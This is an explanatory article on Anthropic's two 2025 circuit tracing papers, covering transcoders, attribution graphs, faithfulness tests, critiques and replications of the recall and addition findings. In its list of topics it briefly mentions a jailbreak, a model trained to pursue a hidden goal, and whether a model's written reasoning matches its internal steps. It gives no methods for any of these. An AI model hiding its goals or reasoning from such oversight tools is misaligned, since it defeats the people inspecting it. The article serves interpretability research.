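# Anthropic's circuit tracing papers: publishing an interpretability method and its findings separately

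## The two papers and how they divide the work

Circuit tracing is a technique for following the internal steps a language model takes to turn text into the next word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by breaking their computations into parts a person can understand. On 27 March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two long papers about it. The methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes and tests the technique. The findings paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports the results of applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

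Readers therefore need both papers to judge a finding, because most of the evidence about the method behind it is in a different paper from the claim itself. Research of this kind was the main work of Anthropic's interpretability team for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team had since shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about eighteen months.

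### How the tool makes a model's steps visible

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. The information passes through a stack of layers of two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, so an earlier word can affect how a later one is processed. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information at a single position, using many artificial neurons that each output a number.

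Many of a model's neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

That explanation underlies both 2025 papers, and researchers now dispute it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned units meant to improve on them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part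 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Other Anthropic researchers, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still hold the older view. Ameisen and colleagues had already written in 2025 that raw neurons could replace learned units in their procedure and still give useful insights, although the learned units did better on their measures.

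Those learned units are called features. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a step in an argument. The team obtained features by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the model's internal state at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. In the simpler per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the layer it reads from. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at passages on which it is active, and sometimes at the tokens it makes the model more likely to output.

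Replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original but copies it imperfectly. The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns at the original model's values for that prompt and add corrections for the transcoder's errors, so the output matches the original exactly. Because the construction guarantees this match, it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps. The team uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which they do.

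The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Some of its nodes are error nodes, which represent computation the transcoder failed to capture, and nobody can interpret them. Even after an algorithm removes the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

An early example in the methods paper shows how researchers get from a graph to an explanation. The authors gave 18L, a small 18-layer research model, the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at the words Digital, Analytics and Group. On each path, features for the word contribute to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these contribute to a "say DAG" feature. Three features respond to the word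 "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters here, so the authors merged the three by hand into one labelled group, called a supernode. They had tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so the diagrams in both papers depend partly on human judgement.

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers use intervention experiments to test its claims about the original. They change features inside the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the acronym, the authors suppressed several supernodes, one at a time, by setting all the features in each to the opposite of their normal values. Suppressing a word weakened the features for its initial. The "say DA_" group responded to suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph implied. The word "National"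 had almost no influence in the graph. The authors suspect that it acts by changing where the model's attention goes, which their method holds fixed and cannot explain.

### What went into each paper

Ameisen and colleagues say they aim to describe and validate the method in detail, with a few case studies for illustration. They explain how to train the transcoder, build and prune the graphs, and read them in the team's interactive viewer. They evaluate whether people can understand the features, how much of the model's behaviour the graphs account for, and how faithful the mechanisms are; many of these measures were new. Besides the acronym, the case studies cover a question about Michael Jordan's sport and the sum 36+59. To help others repeat the work, the authors estimate the computing time needed for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Training a transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version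 would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 processor, and a larger one for the 9-billion version about 3,844 hours.

The paper then describes the tool's failures at length, with worked counterexamples. In one, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", and Haiku supplies "Sally". The attribution graph shows little more than that the name occurred earlier, not how the model found it. Earlier methods could explain this behaviour in simpler models, so the authors concede that the case might count as a regression. In another, they looked for a feature active on each of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They found none, which suggests that a label such as "say 'during'" is broader than any single feature it describes.

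The findings paper has a different balance. After a short overview of the method without formulas, Lindsey and colleagues take up ten topics:

- recalling a fact in two steps
- planning in rhymed verse
- concepts shared between languages
- addition
- medical diagnosis
- telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the false answers that result when this goes wrong
- refusing harmful requests
- a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards
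- whether the reasoning a model writes down matches its internal steps
- a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal

Most of the case studies in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" follow the same steps: building a graph, grouping its nodes by hand, drawing a simplified diagram, and testing it with interventions. The paper describes its limitations briefly and refers readers to the methods paper for a fuller discussion, as well as for the choice of intervention strengths and the difficulties in interpreting the results. As a result, several of the most specific negative results about Haiku, including "Aunt Sally" and "during", are in the methods paper, while the paper devoted to Haiku gives the successes in detail and the technical failures only in outline.

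The division between the papers is also inexact in other ways. The addition study in the methods paper uses Haiku, where the patterns were clearer than in 18L, and the findings paper draws on that study for one of its general conclusions about how the model works. For the hidden-goal study, the team trained another transcoder, with 10 million features, on a different model. The methods paper says its companion contains nine case studies, but the findings paper lists open questions for ten topics.

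Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published the same day as the two papers, introduced them to the general public and described some of their findings in a few paragraphs each.

### One team, one venue

Ameisen is first author of the methods paper and Lindsey of the findings paper, but the same 27 people wrote both. The same eight have the lead or core roles, and Joshua Batson is the contact for both. The acknowledgments overlap so closely that those in the methods paper include thanks for help with the hidden-goal study, which is in the findings paper.

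Invited readers provided the outside scrutiny before publication. Both papers thank the same 35 people for comments on a draft. They include prominent researchers from other institutions, such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as well as Yaniv Nikankin, whose earlier account of arithmetic in language models broadly agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues found for addition. These are qualified critics, and the authors write that they used the feedback, but the readers could not block publication. Neither paper mentions review by a journal or conference.

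Both papers appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic team's own online publication. The thread publishes full papers and much less substantial work, such as a short note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, a series that the team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Related work later appeared outside the thread, in the proceedings of an academic workshop. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors include Lindsey and Ameisen, describes a software library for finding circuits of this kind. The library makes the technique easier for others to use, but the paper's publication doesn't mean that referees assessed the Haiku findings.

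The methods paper is only a limited check on the findings paper, because the same team developed the method, designed its tests and chose the cases.

### How far the findings claim to reach

Lindsey and colleagues found their success rate hard to quantify, but estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases, which are successes, as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context but not a guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They also call the cases a biased sample, shaped by what the tool can detect. Even a successful study captures a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the simplified diagrams leave out more. The one-quarter estimate depends on what these researchers found satisfying, so another team might arrive at a different number.

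The authors settled the feature labels and supernodes before measuring what an intervention did, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the result. They also tried to run the intervention experiments only after picking a case, which reduces the risk that they kept just the cases that passed. These precautions fall short of preregistration, where researchers record their predictions before they see the data. The authors say the case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this judgment subjective and acknowledge that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison.

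They are even more cautious about safety. They write that if the tool found no problem in a model, that should count as only very modest evidence that the model isn't dangerous, because the tool could easily have missed a problem.

The findings paper refers readers to the methods paper for a more systematic evaluation. It adds, however, that qualitative case studies are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, just as the worth of a microscope lies in the discoveries made with it. The tests give readers reason to take the discoveries seriously, and those discoveries are in turn a large part of the case for the method. A striking but false discovery would make the method look better than it is, so the interventions on the original model are very important.

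### Earlier and later practice

Earlier work presented the method and the findings in one paper. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* described both a technique for extracting millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the features it found, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that made the model describe itself as the bridge when researchers amplified it. Anthropic noted then that it still had to find the circuits these features took part in, which the 2025 papers set out to do. Also in 2024, Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits on individual prompts, and published the method and the circuits together. Ameisen and colleagues name that work as one of the two closest to their own. In both cases, readers could find the tests behind a result in the same paper, though each paper had fewer case studies to include.

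Researchers have since published other pairs, dividing the work in different ways. Shone and Dunlap's defence of neurons came out in November 2026 with a companion on safety uses, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), supplied the experiments to accompany Cammarata's more informal essay.

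The introductions and discussions of the two 2025 papers don't explain why the work was split between them, and neither does the public post. Ameisen and colleagues come closest when they hope for "a clear flywheel between decomposition methods and 'biology' results", in which structure found in a particular model inspires better tools, and those tools reveal more of the model's behaviour. This is a reason to do both kinds of work, but it would apply equally to a single paper.

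## How the methods paper tested the tool, and what later tests found

Every graph in the findings paper depends on the cross-layer transcoder, so to judge the findings, readers first need to know how the transcoder works and how closely it copies the model.

### From features to a graph

The transcoder reads from the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. As Ameisen and colleagues define it, an encoder at layer $\ell$ turns the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ into feature activations $a^{\ell}$:

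$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

The matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ measures how strongly each feature's pattern is present. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, so most features stay inactive. Decoders then turn the active features into a prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP layer's true output $y^{\ell}$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

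The sum includes features from every layer up to $\ell$, so each feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to.

Training minimises the squared error between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, added up over the layers, plus a penalty for using many features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly it levels off. The term $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, a detail that became important in later criticism. Neither part of the training objective measures whether the transcoder reaches its prediction by the same steps as the model.

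To draw a graph, the team uses the local replacement model for the prompt. The arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the linear routes from the source's decoders to the target's encoder. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, for example, adds 2 to the target's input. A negative weight means that the source inhibits the target.

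This arithmetic works only if contributions add up, so the team fixes the attention patterns. An attention layer first computes which earlier positions are relevant, which is nonlinear, and then copies information from them, which is linear once the pattern is fixed. The team also fixes the denominators the model uses to rescale its residual stream, and the transcoder features bypass the nonlinear MLP layers. The only operations left between any two features are multiplication by constants and addition, so the incoming arrows sum exactly to a feature's input before the threshold.

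The drawback is that the graphs don't show why the model attended to particular positions, as in the "Aunt Sally" case. In a harder example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers and that affect the result, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

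### What the tests measured

The most demanding test runs the replacement model without prompt-specific corrections, so an error anywhere can spoil the output. With the largest transcoder for 18L, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts where 18L was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes easy predictions, so the figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text.

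Reconstruction error is one of the few measures the team reports for both models. The best 18L transcoder had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The Haiku transcoder had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features. Most of the published findings therefore came from the less accurate transcoder, even though it had three times as many features in total. In one case where the analysis failed, the model had refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

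Two further scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features. The completeness score gives partial credit and measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features. On one prompt that 18L completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Other researchers have adopted both scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) used them on 100 prompts to compare ways of limiting the number of active features, and its new variant scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. A higher score means less of the graph is unexplained, but it doesn't establish that the explained part is correct.

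Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening on the model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how the features downstream responded. The graph's influence scores and the measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of features in the same order. They don't say in the text whether the model was 18L or Haiku. They compared only the size of each effect, so the correlation doesn't test whether the graph correctly separates features that excite from features that inhibit.

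A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two models' internal states had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. The detailed results for 18L range from 60% to 80%, depending on the kind of disturbance. The differences then compounded from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. The authors conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level" but leave substantial room for improvement. This loss of accuracy across layers is more worrying for the findings about Haiku than any of the other figures, because many of those findings describe chains of several steps.

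### Why some confirmations are weak

The case studies also use interventions, but on chosen groups of features. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its effect separately at each one could count the same effect twice. The team avoids this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. After the last layer in the range, the MLP layers run normally, while the attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

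This procedure makes some agreement almost inevitable. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making a word more likely. A's direct effect on B travels along the same linear weights that the researchers used to draw the arrow, so suppressing A will nearly always weaken B. If the range ends at the layer where B takes its input, the result is guaranteed. So it is unsurprising that suppressing "Digital" in the acronym example weakened the features for an initial D. The informative results are whether C changes and whether the model becomes less likely to write "DAG".

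The researchers also had some freedom in setting up each experiment. They usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they pushed it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They describe their choice of these strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc". In the acronym case, suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect at a strength of −1, but a clear one at −5. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger push is needed to compensate. That is plausible, but a strong push can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

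Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of these confirmations are trivial. They consider the effects on the model's output the most important evidence, because outputs are simple to interpret and the patching procedure doesn't fix them in advance. This is a good answer to the objection that the experiments had to succeed. But the effects on output don't fully establish that the model followed a particular sequence of steps, since different internal routes could change the output in the same way. The evidence is stronger when the researchers predict a specific new answer than when they predict only that the old answer will become less likely.

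### The microscope argument

These limits matter more because each paper relies partly on the other. It would be circular to trust the tool because of its findings while trusting those findings because of the tool.

There is still a strong case for judging the tool by its discoveries, as one would judge a microscope. Nobody has a list of Haiku's true mechanisms to check the tool against, so the available metrics are substitutes. A transcoder could score well on them even if its features meant nothing to a human reader. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graph scores as a guide for improving the tool, not as quantities to maximise. If a tool reveals specific mechanisms nobody had guessed, and then lets researchers change a model's answers in the way they predicted, it has achieved something that a low reconstruction error cannot demonstrate.

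Biologists trust a microscope because they can check what they see in other ways, such as preparing the sample differently or using another instrument. A transcoder needs such checks even more. It is trained to copy outputs using few features, so a tidy structure in a graph may come from that training and not from the model. The published cases are also a selected sample, drawn from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying results. Testing how interventions change Haiku's output is only a partly independent check, because the features the researchers change come from the transcoder. A stronger test is to apply the tool where the mechanism is already known, either because other researchers found it by different means or because someone built it by hand.

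### Tests against known mechanisms

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* took the first approach. The company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, an old and well-studied OpenAI model. The resulting replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, in line with the results for 18L. Goodfire then gave GPT-2 the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

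The transcoder recovered part of this. Goodfire selected the most influential features from the graph for that one prompt, then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts to see which numbers each feature promoted. In ordinary text, several features were active just before larger numbers, as expected of a "greater-than" mechanism. But on the task, the top-ranked feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 when the starting year was 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers. Goodfire notes that combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit, and that its measure of what a feature promotes was designed for neurons. The result is evidence that the tool can find relevant parts,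 but weaker evidence that those parts reproduce the known mechanism.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) took the other approach. Chris Olah, an author of both circuit tracing papers, started from a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It needs two simple neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on varied data learned this solution. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a new feature that responded to this input and produced the whole answer at once. It had memorised the input, whereas the original network processes it like any other.

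This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when the transcoder uses one feature for the common input than when it uses three. To fix this, Olah added a penalty for differences between the two networks' Jacobians, which describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. Still, one clear example is enough to show that a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original network's.

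### When two steps become one

Ameisen and colleagues had already identified a risk specific to the cross-layer design. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. Merging makes a graph much easier to read, but here it hid Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the per-layer graph showed. If these features also interact this way in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

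*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, showed this kind of failure in a network whose mechanism the researchers had set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer has four neurons, and ReLU turns negative values into zero:

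- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both XORs are true. The network therefore works in two steps, and the second step needs the results of the first.

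The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced every output exactly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Another four detected when one of the XORs was false. A graph from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with no role for e, f, g and h in producing it. But the real network no longer produces the right answer if the connection between its layers is cut. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step.

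The researchers trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors. For N vectors of equal length, the joined length grows with the square root of N rather than with N, so an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. Activating a separate feature at a later layer usually adds more, so training tends to produce features that read from early layers and write to much later ones.

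Their evidence from real language models is less direct. On GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly even activity. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared graphs for several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs they built up steadily through the model. This is what the theory predicts, but the Gemma transcoders came from two different teams, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

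The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. Gemma's true mechanism is unknown, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct, but the successful intervention on new text favours the per-layer explanation.

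In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea but replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input and still be different methods. The objection is reasonable for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour, but it has less force against the findings paper, because many of that paper's claims are about the steps a model takes to reach its output.

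Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that the toy network does use two steps, and that the training objective makes such omissions systematic. A third reader had tried one of the proposed remedies, penalising each layer's decoder separately, while training transcoders for the Qwen 3 models. It made little difference to how evenly the active features were spread across layers. The trial was informal, but it casts some doubt on the remedy and perhaps on the explanation behind it.

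It remains unclear how common the problem is. In the methods paper's perturbation tests, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders were about equally faithful in direction, so either the problem is rare in 18L or averaging over many perturbations hides it. In both toy networks, the error made the network appear to look up an answer that it actually computes. If the same bias affects Haiku's graphs, an apparent shortcut deserves more suspicion than an intermediate step.

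### Doubts about transcoders in general

Switching to per-layer transcoders would still leave some doubts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They separated features that closely match a single neuron in the original model from the rest. Using Jacobians, as Olah had suggested, they found that the neuron-like features accounted for most of the agreement with the original MLP layers. These features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In one comparison, about 9,800 of roughly 32,000 features had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of those were neuron-like. The other features often represented recognisable concepts, so a feature can be easy to interpret without corresponding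 to a stable part of the model's computation. The study did not cover cross-layer transcoders.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose dividing up a model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. They judge that methods such as transcoders are not yet fully satisfactory in mechanistic faithfulness. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, their method preserved more of the model's performance than either kind of transcoder for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods towards the same objectives, although theirs held up better on an objective it had not been trained for. But the model's output broke down when an algorithm searched long enough for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to disturb.

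## Two-step recall and addition: findings rechecked by other means

A finding made with a flawed tool can still be right, and researchers can check it by looking for the same mechanism with a different tool. They have done this for two of the findings about Haiku. The account of how it recalls a state capital has held up well. The broad account of how it adds has also held up, but its most distinctive detail is disputed.

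### Naming a state capital

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku does some of both.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" excite a "say a capital" group. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group excite "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "say Austin", which the researchers interpret as a shortcut.

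To test the graph, the team suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed Texas. The team's way of intervening nearly guarantees some of these effects, so the changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence. Haiku named the capitals of other states when Dallas was suppressed, and gave answers that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

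For the most demanding test, the team first ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital. Replacements that weren't US states also changed the answer, but they had to be activated more strongly.

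The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer passes through Texas and how much comes directly from Dallas. Cross-layer transcoders have a known tendency to skip intermediate steps, which could make a real sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin appear as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. That tendency wouldn't explain a false Texas step. This suggests that the direct path is more doubtful than the two-step one, though this is an untested inference.

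### The same question in other models

Several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind surveyed the results in a joint post. They report that the rebuilt versions reproduced many of the original findings, though with gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret. The behaviours in these small open models were often less interesting than Haiku's.

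In one case, they examined Google's Gemma 2 2B, which they call a relatively weak model, completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features became active before "say Austin" features, but there were also direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The software library behind much of this work first supported Gemma with per-layer transcoders. If those produced this graph, the cross-layer fault cannot explain the direct paths, and it is more believable that the model uses a shortcut.

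In other cases in the post, it can be hard to separate a model's behaviour from the tool's. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the models really combine such rough cues or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several, and repeating the study with the same kind of tool can't settle that.

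Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, did without a transcoder. In work released in January 2026, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced the answers through the model's own neurons, giving each neuron $v$ the score

$$\text{score}(v) = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

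where $a_v$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the sum of the scores the model gives its five likeliest next tokens. The derivative measures how much $m$ would change if the activation changed slightly. To calculate it, the researchers treat the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers, including its attention patterns. Their method therefore has the same blind spot as Anthropic's, since it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. But it leaves the model's own computation intact, so it needs no error nodes.

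For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of $m$. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories from the Haiku study, although some labels fit their neurons only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron concerns words ending in "un".

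They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed Llama's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions in the set.

These results are strong evidence that the two-step mechanism isn't an artifact of transcoders. However, the researchers already knew which groups they hoped to find, and they chose 23 of the 257 neurons.

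The same four researchers addressed this in April 2026 by automating the analysis. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which words in the prompt activated each neuron and which possible answers the neuron made more or less likely, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model proposes labels for each group, another predicts the group's behaviour from each label, and the system keeps the label that gives the best predictions. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups, which they set at 64.

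Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The researchers set the neurons in one group at a time to zero, a milder change than the negative values used on Haiku. Most groups made little difference on their own, but three results stand out:

- Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
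- Without a group that works against southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

The switch to "Texas" suggests that Llama had identified the state and that naming its capital is a separate operation. The result for "Dallas Texas" is harder to interpret, because the system merged the city and the state into one group. "Austin" also remained the top answer, so it had support from outside the group, perhaps from a direct path or other Texas neurons.

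On eight groups that people had put together, the system's language-model labels predicted what activated a group about as well as an expert's labels did, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779 respectively. They were better than the expert's at predicting a group's effect on the answer, at 0.812 against 0.648. The comparison may favour the system, though, because a language model did the scoring and the system could choose the best of 20 attempts.

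None of these repeats used Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released. They make the Haiku finding more credible by showing that other models recall such facts in a similar way.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues present the main analysis of addition and most of the tests in the methods paper. The findings paper summarises the mechanism, then shows where else Haiku uses it.

Addition suits this kind of research well because the team could check a feature on every relevant input. They gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. A diagonal line means the feature responds to a particular total, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to particular last digits.

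For 36+59, the graph shows Haiku working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel. On the last-digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On the other path, features for the approximate sizes of the numbers being added lead to "the sum is near 92". Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The team also describes a path of intermediate precision.

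They call features such as "6 plus 9" lookup table features, since each one works like an entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs some step of this kind. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a weighted sum of information about the two numbers, so for any feature $f$:

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose one feature detected every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, which would make the left side of the equation large. At least one term on the right would then have to be large too, so the feature would also be wrongly active for 1+3 or 2+4. A feature therefore can't detect a total in one step, and there must be an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum.

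The interventions supported the claim that the paths are separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the features for approximate size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the rest of that path but left the last-digit features mostly intact.

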